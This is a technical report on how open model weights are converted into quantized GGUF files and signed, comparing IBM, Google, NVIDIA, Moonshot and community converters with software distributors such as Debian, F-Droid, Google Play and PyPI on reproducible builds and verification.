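2. The workflow downloads the source weights from Hugging Face and converts them to a 16-bit GGUF file.
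3. llama.cpp's quantizer makes one file for each format on the list.
4. The workflow runs the files in llama.cpp to check that they load and respond.
5. It uploads them to a repository with the source model's name plus "-GGUF".

Other workflows then upload the finished files to Ollama's registry and Docker Hub. The Ollama workflow adds a chat template, a system prompt and settings, so Ollama users get more than the file on Hugging Face.

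A Granite model qualifies only if it comes from IBM's official Hugging Face account, an IBM partner's software supports it, and a public tutorial, demo or similar page refers to it. IBM supports fifteen formats for language models, one at 16 bits and fourteen quantized ones from 2 to 8 bits. It supports only four for the Guardian models, which screen for harmful content, and only the 16-bit format for its document-reading model.

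For most models, the guide also records software versions that worked. For Granite 4.2, these are llama.cpp build b9850 and version 5.8.0 of the Transformers library. IBM keeps compiled copies of the quantizer in the same GitHub repository, so an outsider could run IBM's own program without having to guess which compiler it used. IBM discloses far more than most converters do, but gaps remain. A version that worked may not be the one used to make a particular published file, and IBM lists two builds for one Guardian model. Its instructions for compiling the quantizer by hand also leave floating-point contraction at the compiler's default. Nobody seems to have published a rebuild of these files.

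IBM's tests before release are quite light. The basic one confirms that a model starts and answers. IBM's example of a manual test for a language model is to ask why the sky is blue and look for words such as "Rayleigh" or "scatter". A badly damaged copy could pass, because some of the broken Qwen copies that Patodiya found still wrote fluent sentences. IBM is adding a larger suite that covers tool use and answering questions from documents, but it is proprietary. After release, IBM can run three public benchmarks on each language model file and put the scores on an internal dashboard, which it shares on request.

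The guide doesn't mention an importance matrix. If IBM doesn't use one, its 2-bit and 3-bit copies of small models are in the group where Patodiya found all seven failures, so those files most need a proper test.

### Whether IBM signs the small files

IBM announced that it signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, and its *granite-4.1-8b* page lists a signature file next to the four weight files. The signature also covers the README, so IBM would need to re-sign the model after any edit to the description. IBM last updated the signature about a month after the weights, around the same time as the README. It still calls model signing an experimental feature.

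IBM's pipeline guide has no step for signing the quantized copies, and its *granite-4.0-h-tiny-GGUF* page directs readers to the source model without explaining how to check a signature. A laptop user can therefore verify the 16-bit weights, which they probably won't run, but has no documented way to verify the 4-bit file.

To sign its quantized copies, IBM would need a separate signature for each file. An OpenSSF signature covers a whole folder, and the check fails if a file is missing. Most users want only one version, and all fifteen versions of an 8-billion-weight model together take up nearly 90 gigabytes.

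IBM already does something like this for adapters, which are small add-ons that give a model an extra skill. Its *granitelib core r1.0* page explains how to verify each adapter's signature. The adapters are signed by `Granite-sign@ibm.com`, while the instructions for the main models name `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. An app that checks Granite files therefore needs a record of which identity signs which release.

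IBM could also add GitHub attestations, since it already builds the files in GitHub workflows. Its upload script can put the workflow's name and run number in the Hugging Face commit message, which helps people find the right run. But anyone with write access to the repository could type the same message, whereas GitHub signs an attestation.

Qwen also issues GGUF files, usually in fewer formats. For Qwen3-8B, it offers five, from 4 to 8 bits. Some of its larger files are split into several parts. IBM notes that Ollama can't load split GGUF files, and gives Qwen's copy of Qwen2.5-14B as its example. Ollama users may therefore need someone else's copy even though an official one exists.

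### Training a model to cope with rounding

IBM's pipeline makes the same kind of copy that a volunteer could make. Google does something more ambitious for its Gemma models. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the developer rounds the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. The software makes a temporary copy of the weights and rounds it to 4-bit values.
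2. The model uses the rounded copy to predict the next word fragment.
3. The software compares the prediction with a target.
4. It adjusts the underlying full-precision weights to bring the next prediction closer.

Google ran about 5,000 steps of quantization-aware training on Gemma 3, using the original model's predicted probabilities as the target. It reported that this removed 54 percent of the increase in perplexity caused by quantizing to Q4_0, a simple 4-bit format.

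Suppose a model adds two weights of 0.149 each, for a total of 0.298, and the scale is 0.060. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of the scale gives 0.120 + 0.120 = 0.240. Training can change the second weight to 0.180, giving 0.120 + 0.180 = 0.300, which works much better even though that weight is slightly further from its original value. Some quantization methods, such as GPTQ, make similar corrections within one layer. Training adjusts every layer at once, based on the model's final predictions.

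A converter can't get Google's QAT weights by rounding the ordinary Gemma release. Training the model themselves would take much more computing power and produce a new model rather than a faithful copy. A witness can't practically repeat Google's training, so users have to rely on Google for the step from the ordinary weights to the QAT weights.

Google offers official Q4_0 GGUF files for all five sizes of Gemma 4. For the two smallest, it also offers a mobile format that stores some layers in 2 bits and cuts the smallest model's memory needs from 11.4 gigabytes to 1.1. Google also releases the 16-bit weights produced by quantization-aware training (QAT), so everything done after that training can be checked. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google recommends these weights to people who want to convert the model to other formats.

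### A converter's copy that may be closer to the original

Training a model for 4-bit quantization helps only if the quantizer then stores the values the model learned. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* analysis reports that llama.cpp's standard Q4_0 conversion often doesn't store them.

The trouble is in the scales. Suppose training has left a block of weights at exact multiples of 0.060. A quantizer that used 0.060 as the scale would store the block perfectly. llama.cpp's basic Q4_0 rule instead picks the scale that gives the largest weight the code −8, which here is 0.420 / 8 = 0.0525:

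| Trained weight | Code at scale 0.060 | Restored | Code at scale 0.0525 | Restored |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.300 | 5 | 0.300 | 6 | 0.315 |
| −0.120 | −2 | −0.120 | −2 | −0.105 |
| 0.060 | 1 | 0.060 | 1 | 0.0525 |
| −0.420 | −7 | −0.420 | −8 | −0.420 |

Three of the four weights change unnecessarily. A smaller problem is that Google's weights and llama.cpp use different 16-bit formats for the scale. Unsloth found that a plain conversion matched only 24.77 percent of the QAT model exactly. Unsloth's own method of choosing scales raised the match to 99.96 percent.

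Unsloth also measured how often each copy's top choice for the next word fragment agreed with that of the 16-bit QAT model:

| Gemma 4 model | Plain Q4_0 size | Agreement | Unsloth size | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E2B | 3.35 GB | 89.3% | 2.62 GB | 98.2% |
| E4B | 5.15 GB | 90.9% | 4.22 GB | 98.5% |
| 12B | 6.98 GB | 74.1% | 6.72 GB | 88.8% |
| 26B | 14.44 GB | 70.2% | 14.25 GB | 85.6% |
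| 31B | 17.65 GB | 87.9% | 17.29 GB | 96.7% |

Unsloth has an interest in the result, and agreement with the 16-bit model isn't the same as doing well on real tasks. Unsloth's comparison is also with a plain conversion, which may or may not be what Google published. One uploader's page, *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0*, lists Google's official file at 14.44 gigabytes, the same size as the plain conversion in Unsloth's table. The matching size is only a hint that the two are the same, since better scales wouldn't make the file larger. Anyone could settle the question by quantizing Google's 16-bit QAT weights with the standard tool and comparing the result with the official file.

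If Google did use the standard tool, its official file is genuine, but a third-party converter's file is closer to the model Google trained. An app that accepted only official copies would then give its users the worse file.

QAT also makes an unusual copy easier to check. Unsloth attributes the 99.96 percent match to "some hacks", so a rebuilder might not know how to repeat the conversion. They could still restore the weights from Unsloth's file and compare them directly with Google's 16-bit QAT weights, which would expose any widespread tampering. But the remaining 0.04 percent of a 26-billion-weight model is about ten million values, more than enough for a targeted edit like the one Liu and Tsai made.

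### Models that are small from the start

Some publishers don't release a full-precision version. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights already in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and had trained the models to work at that precision. MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32 with one 8-bit scale per block, so it uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. Moonshot has trained its Kimi K2 models for 4-bit weights starting with K2 Thinking in November 2025.

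The source weights of such a model are already quantized. GGUF can store MXFP4 blocks as they are, so a converter who repackages gpt-oss doesn't have to round those weights again, and a witness can expect every code and scale to match. An attacker therefore can't pass off changes to them as rounding differences. But the publisher's signature still doesn't cover the GGUF file.

Kimi's 4-bit format differs from llama.cpp's, so careless conversion could cause the same mismatch as with Gemma. The Kimi K2 models also have about a trillion weights and take up around 600 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so hardly anyone can run them at home. People with less memory need a much smaller copy, and for that they must again rely on a converter.

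### NVIDIA's signatures

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model version in the OpenSSF format just before publishing it, and that the catalogue marks it "Signed".

NVIDIA's policy probably covers quantized versions, although it doesn't mention them by name. It gives each version its own tag and signature, and makes no exception for converted models. NVIDIA's example is a dashcam model that has been pruned (had its less useful weights removed) and exported to another format. A 4-bit version with its own tag would be signed in the same way. Signing each version separately also avoids IBM's problem with large folders, because the user downloads exactly the files that the signature covers.

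The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, even if another organization trained the model. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* guide is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the tag "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that NVIDIA or someone else changed it after Meta released it. NVIDIA is re-signing this model as a converter or distributor would.

Following either guide, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same NGC servers that supply the model and the signature, so an intruder there could try to replace all three. Users would be safer if they saved the certificate in advance or got it through another channel.

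NVIDIA's policy covers NGC, but many people get its models from Hugging Face. The company publishes its own copies there in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for its recent Blackwell chips. NVIDIA describes how it quantized Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, and states that the result matches the 16-bit model on nearly every benchmark. For the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) notes that the published scores come from the official 4-bit file. This is good practice because users can compare their results with scores for the file they have.

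### Working with converters before a release

Before releasing a model, publishers often help others prepare to run it. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio before launching gpt-oss. Google says it partnered with the same three, Unsloth and several other developer tools so that they would support the Gemma 4 QAT models from the first day. Qwen gave Unsloth early access to a Qwen4 model.

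These arrangements help converters find bugs before millions of people download their copies, but they don't mean that the publishers vouch for those copies. None of the three publishers says that it inspected its partners' quantized copies, and a user who sees Unsloth in Google's announcement might easily assume that Google did.

An uploader's closeness to the publisher doesn't guarantee the best copy either. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, compared 53 copies of that model with the 16-bit version on about 250,000 tokens. Unsloth made 21 of the copies, bartowski 27, LM Studio Community three and ggml-org two. The 8-bit copies were identical across all four uploaders. At lower precision, no copy by ggml-org or LM Studio Community was the best for its size, even though ggml-org's members write the quantizer.

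A publisher could vouch for a partner's file with fairly little effort. After testing the file, it could sign a statement that reports the test and gives the hash of the source weights. Users could then rely on the publisher's name without the publisher having to make every copy.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot comes closest to testing other people's work. Many companies offer access to Kimi models on their own servers, and Moonshot noticed that benchmark scores from some of these services were much worse than its own. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company explains that many of the early complaints came from wrong settings, but that further tests found widespread differences between providers. Users couldn't tell whether the model or the provider was at fault. Moonshot therefore released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. It has six parts:

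| Test | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Settings check | Services that accept the wrong settings |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Faults that appear only in long answers, including damage from quantization |
| Tool calls | Tools called at the wrong time or with badly formatted input |
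| SWE-Bench, a coding test | Failures on long tasks with many steps |

A provider has to pass the settings check before the other tests begin. EvalScope, another testing tool, has adopted this check and documents it in its *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* guide. The tool sends requests with settings that Kimi's reasoning mode doesn't allow, and a correct service must reject them. If a service silently accepts them, its users may get worse answers without knowing why.

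The tool-call test compares a provider with Moonshot's own service. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 100 test requests and the provider's does so on 90, with 80 requests in common. The F1 score is twice the number in common divided by the sum of the two counts: 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84. An earlier version of the verifier focused on this test, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* announced that it now covered the K2 Thinking model.

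The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $480 per provider. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch, and has promised a public leaderboard.

The verifier tests a provider's service. A provider could pass with one version of the model and later switch to a cheaper one, so Moonshot needs to repeat the tests without warning. A downloaded GGUF copy is identified by its hash, so one good result stays valid for those exact bytes. Moonshot's approach might therefore work even better for converted copies than for the services it was designed for. The publisher would release the tests, the scoring program and its own model's individual answers, and any converter could then run the tests and publish the results. Moonshot has released all of these except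 the coding test, which depends on a separate sandbox.

### How much the official copies cover

Nobody seems to have counted how many popular models have official quantized copies. Four recent releases give an idea of the range, but they probably make coverage look better than it is because they all come from publishers that document their work.

| Release | Official low-precision files | When | Community copies |
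|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, five sizes | Q4_0 for all, a mobile format for two | About two months after release | Available within days |
| Granite 4.2, three sizes | Up to 14 quantized formats | Date not given | bartowski offers copies |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVFP4 | 11 August 2026 | Not compared |
| Kimi K2.6 | The release itself is mostly 4-bit | At release | Needed for smaller sizes |

The delay is clearest for Gemma 4. Google released the model in early April 2026 and the QAT files on 5 June, according to Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026). By 8 April, Unsloth had published GGUF copies and was already replacing some of them to fix a bug, according to AI Productivity's *Unsloth Pushes Updated Gemma 4 GGUFs*. Users who waited for Google's 4-bit files therefore waited at least 58 days longer than those who used Unsloth's. Since people lose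 interest in most open models within about six weeks, many of those waiting would have lost interest in Gemma 4 by then.

Part of that wait was for the extra training, so it isn't a fair measure of how long an ordinary conversion takes. Google could have published a plain 4-bit copy in April and replaced it in June.

Official files also come in fewer sizes. Google offers the 31B model at one GGUF level, while localbench's comparison includes 53 community copies. IBM is an exception, with almost as many formats as a large converter. Granite 4.2 dates from 25 August (IntuitionLabs, 2026), and bartowski has since published copies of the 8B model too. These differ from IBM's mainly in how they were made. bartowski used an importance matrix and build b10603, about 750 builds newer than the one IBM recorded (*granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*). Some users will reasonably prefer bartowski's copies.

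### What publishers can't easily do

Cost isn't a good reason for a publisher to leave the work to volunteers. At the rates estimated earlier, quantizing a 7B model in 26 sizes costs less than two dollars. Testing costs a few hundred dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of training a model. QAT is more expensive, but a publisher doesn't need it to issue a decent 4-bit copy.

A better objection is that hardware varies. A phone, a Mac and an NVIDIA server work best with different formats, and new chips bring new ones. Google sensibly makes the most popular format itself and releases 16-bit QAT weights for everyone else to convert. A publisher that covered 4, 5 and 8 bits in GGUF would probably serve most laptop users, but people with unusual needs would still have to use a converter's copy.

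Publishers can also be slow to fix mistakes. Google's official QAT files for Gemma 3 had wrong metadata for some control tokens, the special markers that separate parts of a conversation. stduhpf reports in *google-gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf-small* that the error slightly weakened the model in ordinary chat. A signature would not have revealed the error, because Google itself made it. One user found the fault, another shared the steps to repair it, and stduhpf published a corrected, smaller file that had over 5,000 downloads in a month.

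If apps had accepted only files signed by Google, their users would have had to keep the faulty version until Google replaced it. A publisher that signs its copies should therefore give people a public place to report faults and issue corrections quickly. An automated pipeline like IBM's helps, since a maintainer can rerun the whole process by publishing a new tag.

Publishers' corrections also have to reach the people who convert their models. Google updated Gemma 4's chat template in the summer, and danielhanchen of Unsloth added the update to one of its repositories on 17 July. Other converters may have taken longer or never noticed. If each copy came with a process statement naming its source, an app could tell users that the publisher had since changed the template.

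Fine-tuned models are the hardest for publishers to cover. IBM converts only models from its own account, and no publisher could check the thousands of versions that strangers make. QAT may make those versions harder to quantize well, because further training can move the weights away from the values that suit 4 bits. In a Hugging Face discussion, *coder3101 heretic variants of QAT Gemma4*, one participant described a modified model that was "completely broken" and still didn't work after its maker quantized it to Q4_0. The participant blamed the way the maker had added the new training, but nobody in the discussion had tested this properly.

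Anyone who fine-tunes a model is the publisher of the new version, and could sign the source weights and issue a quantized copy. However, a pseudonymous volunteer's signature provides no more assurance than any other converter's.

Publishers also lose interest in old models. IBM's guide lists no software versions for its Granite 3.0 and 3.1 language models, so an outsider trying to rebuild those official files would have to guess which versions IBM used. A company can also close, and its signing identity may then disappear or pass to a buyer. Anyone who still needs a repaired copy of a model its publisher no longer maintains will have to get it from a converter.

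## How other software distributors decided who signs

Open-source programs also tend to reach users through an intermediary, who turns the author's source code into an installable file. Four distributors have handled this differently. Debian is a Linux operating system that volunteers assemble from other people's programs. F-Droid is a store for open-source Android apps, Google Play is Android's main app store, and PyPI is the public collection of Python packages.

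| System | Who builds the file | Who signs | What the user's device checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Debian | Debian | Debian's signature on a list of package hashes |
| F-Droid, by default | F-Droid | F-Droid | The signature on the app |
| F-Droid, if the builds match | The developer, then F-Droid as a check | The developer | The signature on the app |
| Google Play | Google, from the developer's upload | Google | The signature on the app |
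| PyPI, with attestations | Usually a build service the developer uses | The workflow that built it | Usually just the file's hash |

### Debian signs, and others rebuild

Debian's own machines compile most of its packages. Debian then signs a list of package hashes, and the installer on the user's computer checks each download against the list. On its own, this is re-signing, so users have to trust that Debian compiled each package honestly.

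The Reproducible Builds project began in 2014 to let outsiders check builds. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, explain why two honest builds of the same program often differ. The most common reason is that a tool writes the current date into its output. Other reasons are the build folder's name and the order in which the computer listed the files. The project fixed many of these problems in shared tools, for example by giving them a standard way to use the source code's date instead of the current one.

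To find the rest, the project builds every package twice, in environments as different as it can make them. They differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock set 18 months ahead on the second machine. After seven years, over 95 percent of Debian's roughly 30,000 packages produced identical files in both builds.

Debian also needed a record of what went into each build. Its tools write a `.buildinfo` file with the exact versions of the source code and every other package the build used, plus the hashes of the results. A rebuilder uses this file to recreate the build environment. Debian had over 20 million `.buildinfo` files by 2021, whereas Liu and Tsai found no equivalent for popular GGUF files.

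In May 2026, Debian's release team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (quoted in Gevers 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*). Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for an exception.

Debian introduced the rule 12 years after the project started, when few packages would fail it. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, rebuilders could already reproduce over 98 percent of packages on every type of processor. The Reproducible Builds dashboard shows a lower figure, 95.4 percent on ordinary PC processors, because its test deliberately varies the build environment. Gevers considers rebuilds that follow the `.buildinfo` files more relevant to users because they cover the files people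 install.

Users benefit from this work only indirectly, because Debian's standard installer doesn't check the rebuilders' results. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of a stricter installer, repro-threshold. It requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before installing a package, and blocks the installation if the package or any of its dependencies lacks confirmation. Debian also has no transparency log for rebuilders' results. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports that discussions at a 2025 conference led to a wiki page about a possible one.

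Rebuilding packages from source would not have caught the most serious recent attack on Debian's supply chain. In March 2024, Andres Freund was investigating a minor slowdown when he found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems use. A maintainer had spent three years gaining trust before planting it. The malicious code was in the release files that distributors compiled, so anyone who rebuilt the package from those files would have reproduced the backdoor. But the release files differed from the project's public repository, so somebody who built xz from both and compared the results could have noticed. Rebuilding a converted or quantized model has the same weakness when the source weights are malicious, and those weights have no earlier public version to compare them with.

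### F-Droid's two-way rule

On Android, an update must be signed with the same key as the installed app, so whoever holds that key decides what can replace the app.

F-Droid compiles every app it distributes from source code and by default signs the result with its own key, normally a different one for each app. F-Droid's signing document, as quoted on ToS;DR's *Information is provided about security practices*, states that all signing takes place on a dedicated machine with no network connection.

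A developer can instead ask F-Droid to ship the version they signed themselves. F-Droid's *Reproducible Builds* sets out how this works:

1. The developer builds the app, signs it and posts it online. The app's entry at F-Droid gives the address of this file and the key that F-Droid should expect.
2. F-Droid builds the same version from source and leaves it unsigned.
3. F-Droid copies the signature from the developer's file onto its own build.
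4. It checks whether the copied signature is valid. Current Android signatures cover every other byte of the file, so the check succeeds only if the two builds are identical.
5. If it succeeds, F-Droid publishes the developer's file. If it fails, F-Droid skips that version of the app.

This combines signing with witnessing. If a developer adds code that isn't in the public source, the builds won't match, and F-Droid can't change the app because it doesn't have the developer's key. An attacker would have to put the malicious code in the public source, where other people can at least find it.

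F-Droid can also publish both versions, one signed by F-Droid and one signed by the developer. People who installed the F-Droid version keep getting updates, as do people who got the app from the developer or Google Play. New users get the developer's version by default.

F-Droid (2026) reports that it had 4,061 apps at the end of 2025 and built about 21 percent of them, roughly 850, reproducibly with the developer's signature. It once had only six reproducible apps, partly because the process sounded difficult (F-Droid, 2023). Reproducible builds have since become much more common, but F-Droid still signs most apps alone.

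IzzyOnDroid, a smaller store, distributes the files that developers built and uses rebuilding as an extra check. By June 2026 it had reproducible builds for 66.7 percent of its apps and had added an independent builder so that more than one builder could confirm an app. Neo Store, an app for browsing such stores, can now show only reproducible apps.

### When a match later fails

F-Droid also runs a server that rebuilds apps after publication. In April 2026, a user noticed that this server had failed to reproduce two versions of the app sing-box, although F-Droid had published them with the developer's signature. The user suspected a backdoor. In the resulting forum thread, *Add information about who built the source code and signatures and reproducibility*, a contributor explained that the builds had probably matched at first. The later difference was in a file whose contents can depend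 on how many processor cores the machine has.

The same contributor had seen many failed rebuilds, all of them harmless, and argued that most users wouldn't know how to interpret the results. F-Droid shows them on its website but not in its app. Showing rebuild results for models carries the same risk. If an app displays a red mark whenever two files differ, users will either panic or learn to ignore it. Somebody who understands the software should investigate a mismatch before users see it.

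Rebuilding also gets harder as software ages. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) recreated four generations of F-Droid's build system and tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from 2018 to 2026 that F-Droid had once reproduced. About 84 percent still built, and 94 percent of those were identical to the published file, so about 79 percent of the original set could still be reproduced.

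Missing dependencies (other people's code that the app needs) caused about 76 percent of the failed builds, and missing source code caused another 10 percent. Nanni and colleagues contrast this with Nix, a packaging system that preserves old build environments much better. Over 99 percent of old Nix packages still built.

A GGUF conversion has far fewer inputs, but they can disappear too. A publisher may withdraw the source weights, or a volunteer may delete an importance matrix. Witnesses should therefore rebuild a copy soon after release and record the result in a log. A signed match from the first week remains good evidence years later, even if nobody can repeat the conversion.

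### What F-Droid's critics object to

Some security-minded Android users think F-Droid reduces security. In a discussion titled *Are F-Droid risks proven or just theoretical*, critics argue that it adds another party to trust and often delays security updates. They also point out that nobody at F-Droid really reviews the code in each update.

Under the two-way rule, if the developer's file doesn't match, users of the developer-signed version get nothing until somebody fixes the build. A similar rule would do less harm for models, which rarely need urgent security updates, but it would still frustrate people who want a new model on its first day.

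Re-signing has recently caused F-Droid another problem. Google is introducing a rule that links each Android app to a developer with a verified identity, and Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* gives 30 September 2026 as the starting date in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. When F-Droid signs an app, it uses a key that the developer may not have registered. In the forum thread *Moving to distributing self-signed APKs*, one developer first thought Google allowed only one key per app, then found that they could add F-Droid's key to the registration.

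A model publisher such as Qwen could similarly publish a list of converters whose signatures it accepts for its models. An app could use the list to reject copies from anyone else without deciding for itself which converters are reputable, though the list wouldn't show that any particular copy was faithful.

### Google Play holds the developer's key

Developers who publish on Google Play used to sign the finished app themselves. In 2017, Google offered to sign it for them. The developer signs the upload with one key, and Google checks that signature, removes it and signs the app with a second key that Google stores (Google, 2017). Google made this compulsory for new apps in August 2021, when it began to require a format called the app bundle. Google builds and signs several smaller files from each bundle to suit different phones.

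Google's main argument for holding developers' signing keys is that developers lose them. Google (2020) warned that a developer who loses the only signing key can never update the app again. If Google holds that key and the developer loses only the upload key, Google can confirm the developer's identity and issue a new upload key. A central key holder can also improve security for everybody. Google (2026) announced that it would add signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, without requiring any work from developers.

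Mark Murphy, who writes about Android development as CommonsWare, raised the best-known objection. In *Uncomfortable Questions About App Signing* (2020), Murphy imagines a repressive government ordering Google to send altered messaging apps to members of a minority group. Google would sign the altered apps, and the targets' phones would accept them as genuine. If the developer held the key, phones that already had the app would refuse the altered version. Murphy also noticed that Google's staff wrote that they "don't" change developers' code without permission, when the important question was whether they could.

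Murphy proposed a compromise in which developers would upload smaller files made and signed on their own computers with Google's tool, which can already do this. CommonsWare's *Initial Responses to Uncomfortable Questions* (2020) transcribes a video reply from Wojtek Kalicinski of Google, who said that uploading finished files would make publishing harder, when Google wanted to make it simpler and safer. Kalicinski added that Google was looking into other options.

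The result was an optional feature. According to Google's *Code transparency for app bundles*, a developer can include a list of the hashes of the app's code files, signed with a key that Google never sees. The list leaves out images, settings and other files that aren't compiled code. To check the list, somebody has to run a separate tool and get the developer's public key through another channel. In CommonsWare's *Initial Thoughts on Code Transparency* (2021), Murphy points out that Android ignores the list during installation, so Google could remove it from the apps it delivers.

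Murphy warns that Google could do this, but doesn't report any case where it did. Still, harmless changes by Google have already interfered with outside checks. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, publishes a script that lets people compare the Google Play version with its source code. In 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google Play had begun adding language details to some of the app's files, which made the comparison fail. Previously the script could skip the signature files completely, but now it would need rules for which changes inside a file were acceptable.

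Model hubs should learn from this and deliver exactly the bytes that the converter signed. If a hub wants to correct a chat template, it should publish the corrected file as a new copy under the hub's own name. A public log of hashes would also help with Murphy's main worry. A hub that sent one user a special version of a file would have to either log its hash, where others could see it, or send a file whose hash isn't in the log.

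Google's argument about lost keys is weaker for models. A phone won't install an app update signed with a new key, but model files have no such restriction. A volunteer who loses a key can sign future models with another, although users will need a reliable way to learn about the change. A hub therefore has less reason to hold everyone's keys, and the intrusion at Hugging Face in July is a good reason not to.

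### PyPI names the workflow

PyPI resembles Hugging Face most closely, because it distributes files that other people upload. Since late 2024, it has accepted attestations naming the workflow that built a package. In the same year, Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, began attesting the packages it builds. In both cases, installers didn't check the attestations by default when the feature arrived, so users got little protection unless they chose to check them.

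*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how attackers hijacked the GitHub workflow of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package on PyPI, and used it to add a cryptocurrency miner to the package. An attestation wouldn't have stopped the attack, because it would correctly have named the project's own workflow. An independent rebuild from clean source code could have exposed the miner.

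Rebuilding Python packages turns out to be difficult. Dietrich and White tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 10,449 popular releases, after leaving out 1,731 that contained compiled code for particular machines:

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---:|---:|
| Releases that the tool could rebuild | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Rebuilds identical to the published file | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Rebuilds from the same source that were equivalent after normalizing | 60.2% | 78.9% |

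Macaron's most common problem was failing to find the source code, which accounted for 41.9 percent of its failures. Most PyPI developers never planned for anyone to repeat their builds, and people who convert models are in much the same position. Debian's results are better because one organization has spent years fixing packages and records the inputs of every build.

The figures in the last row come from comparing two packages with a tool whose rules ignore certain harmless differences. Many people would accept a package as genuine if only the order of its files had changed. Quantized models have no similar rule, because targeted edits can hide among small differences between weights, so a copy has to match exactly.

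### Why a model should be easier to rebuild

Exact matching is a more realistic goal for models than it was for Debian. Debian had tens of thousands of programs, written in many languages and built with many tools. Almost every GGUF file comes from the same quantizer, so llama.cpp's developers could fix most of the problem for all future files at once.

They could also copy Debian's practice of testing under different conditions. Before each release, they could quantize one small model on an Intel machine and an Apple machine with several compilers, then compare the files. This would take a few minutes and catch a new source of differences before converters started using the release.

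Rebuilding can uncover ordinary mistakes too. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a Debian package that created a secret key during the build. Two builds differed, which led developers to discover that every user had been receiving the same key. Patodiya similarly used rebuilds to trace Ollama's broken copies to their settings.

Size is a bigger obstacle for models, mostly because of downloads and storage. The source weights of a 7B model take about 19 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, much longer than they take to quantize. Dietrich and White's entire study of 12,180 Python releases produced about 1.8 terabytes of data, and converting the 405-billion-weight Llama model alone takes slightly more than that.

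Witnesses may skip the largest models. F-Droid's checking server leaves out apps that need too many resources, and Nanni and colleagues think it lacked the computing power to cover everything in its early years. Users are also least able to convert very large models themselves. Hugging Face could help by letting independent witnesses run rebuilds on machines next to its storage, so that nobody has to transfer the files.

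### Who could turn a bad copy away

The greatest difference between distributing software and distributing models is who can refuse a file. Debian's release team can keep a package out of the next release, F-Droid can skip a version, and a phone can reject an update. Most model converters are independent, anyone can upload to Hugging Face, and llama.cpp will open a GGUF file without checking where it came from.

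Hugging Face shouldn't adopt Debian's rule and block every copy that witnesses can't reproduce. Few existing files would pass, and volunteers would probably take their work elsewhere. Debian adopted the rule only after nearly all its packages could meet it.

Ollama's library and LM Studio's recommended models are better places to start, because both companies already choose what to offer. They could adopt F-Droid's two-way rule. Each company would convert every model itself from the source weights. If the publisher or a well-known volunteer had signed an identical copy, the company would offer it with that signature. Otherwise it would offer its own copy under its own signature, so users wouldn't have to wait for someone to investigate any difference.

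This would be technically simpler than on Android. An Android signature is inside the app, which is why F-Droid has to copy it from one file to another. A GGUF file's signature can be a small separate file, so the publisher, the volunteer and the registry can all sign the same copy without changing it.

The apps that run models would then have to check those signatures by default. They could also adopt a gentler version of Android's rule about updates by remembering which key signed a converter's earlier files and warning the user when that key changes. A volunteer who replaced a lost key could explain the change in advance. An intruder who took over the volunteer's Hugging Face account, but not the signing key, would trigger the warning with the first file they uploaded.
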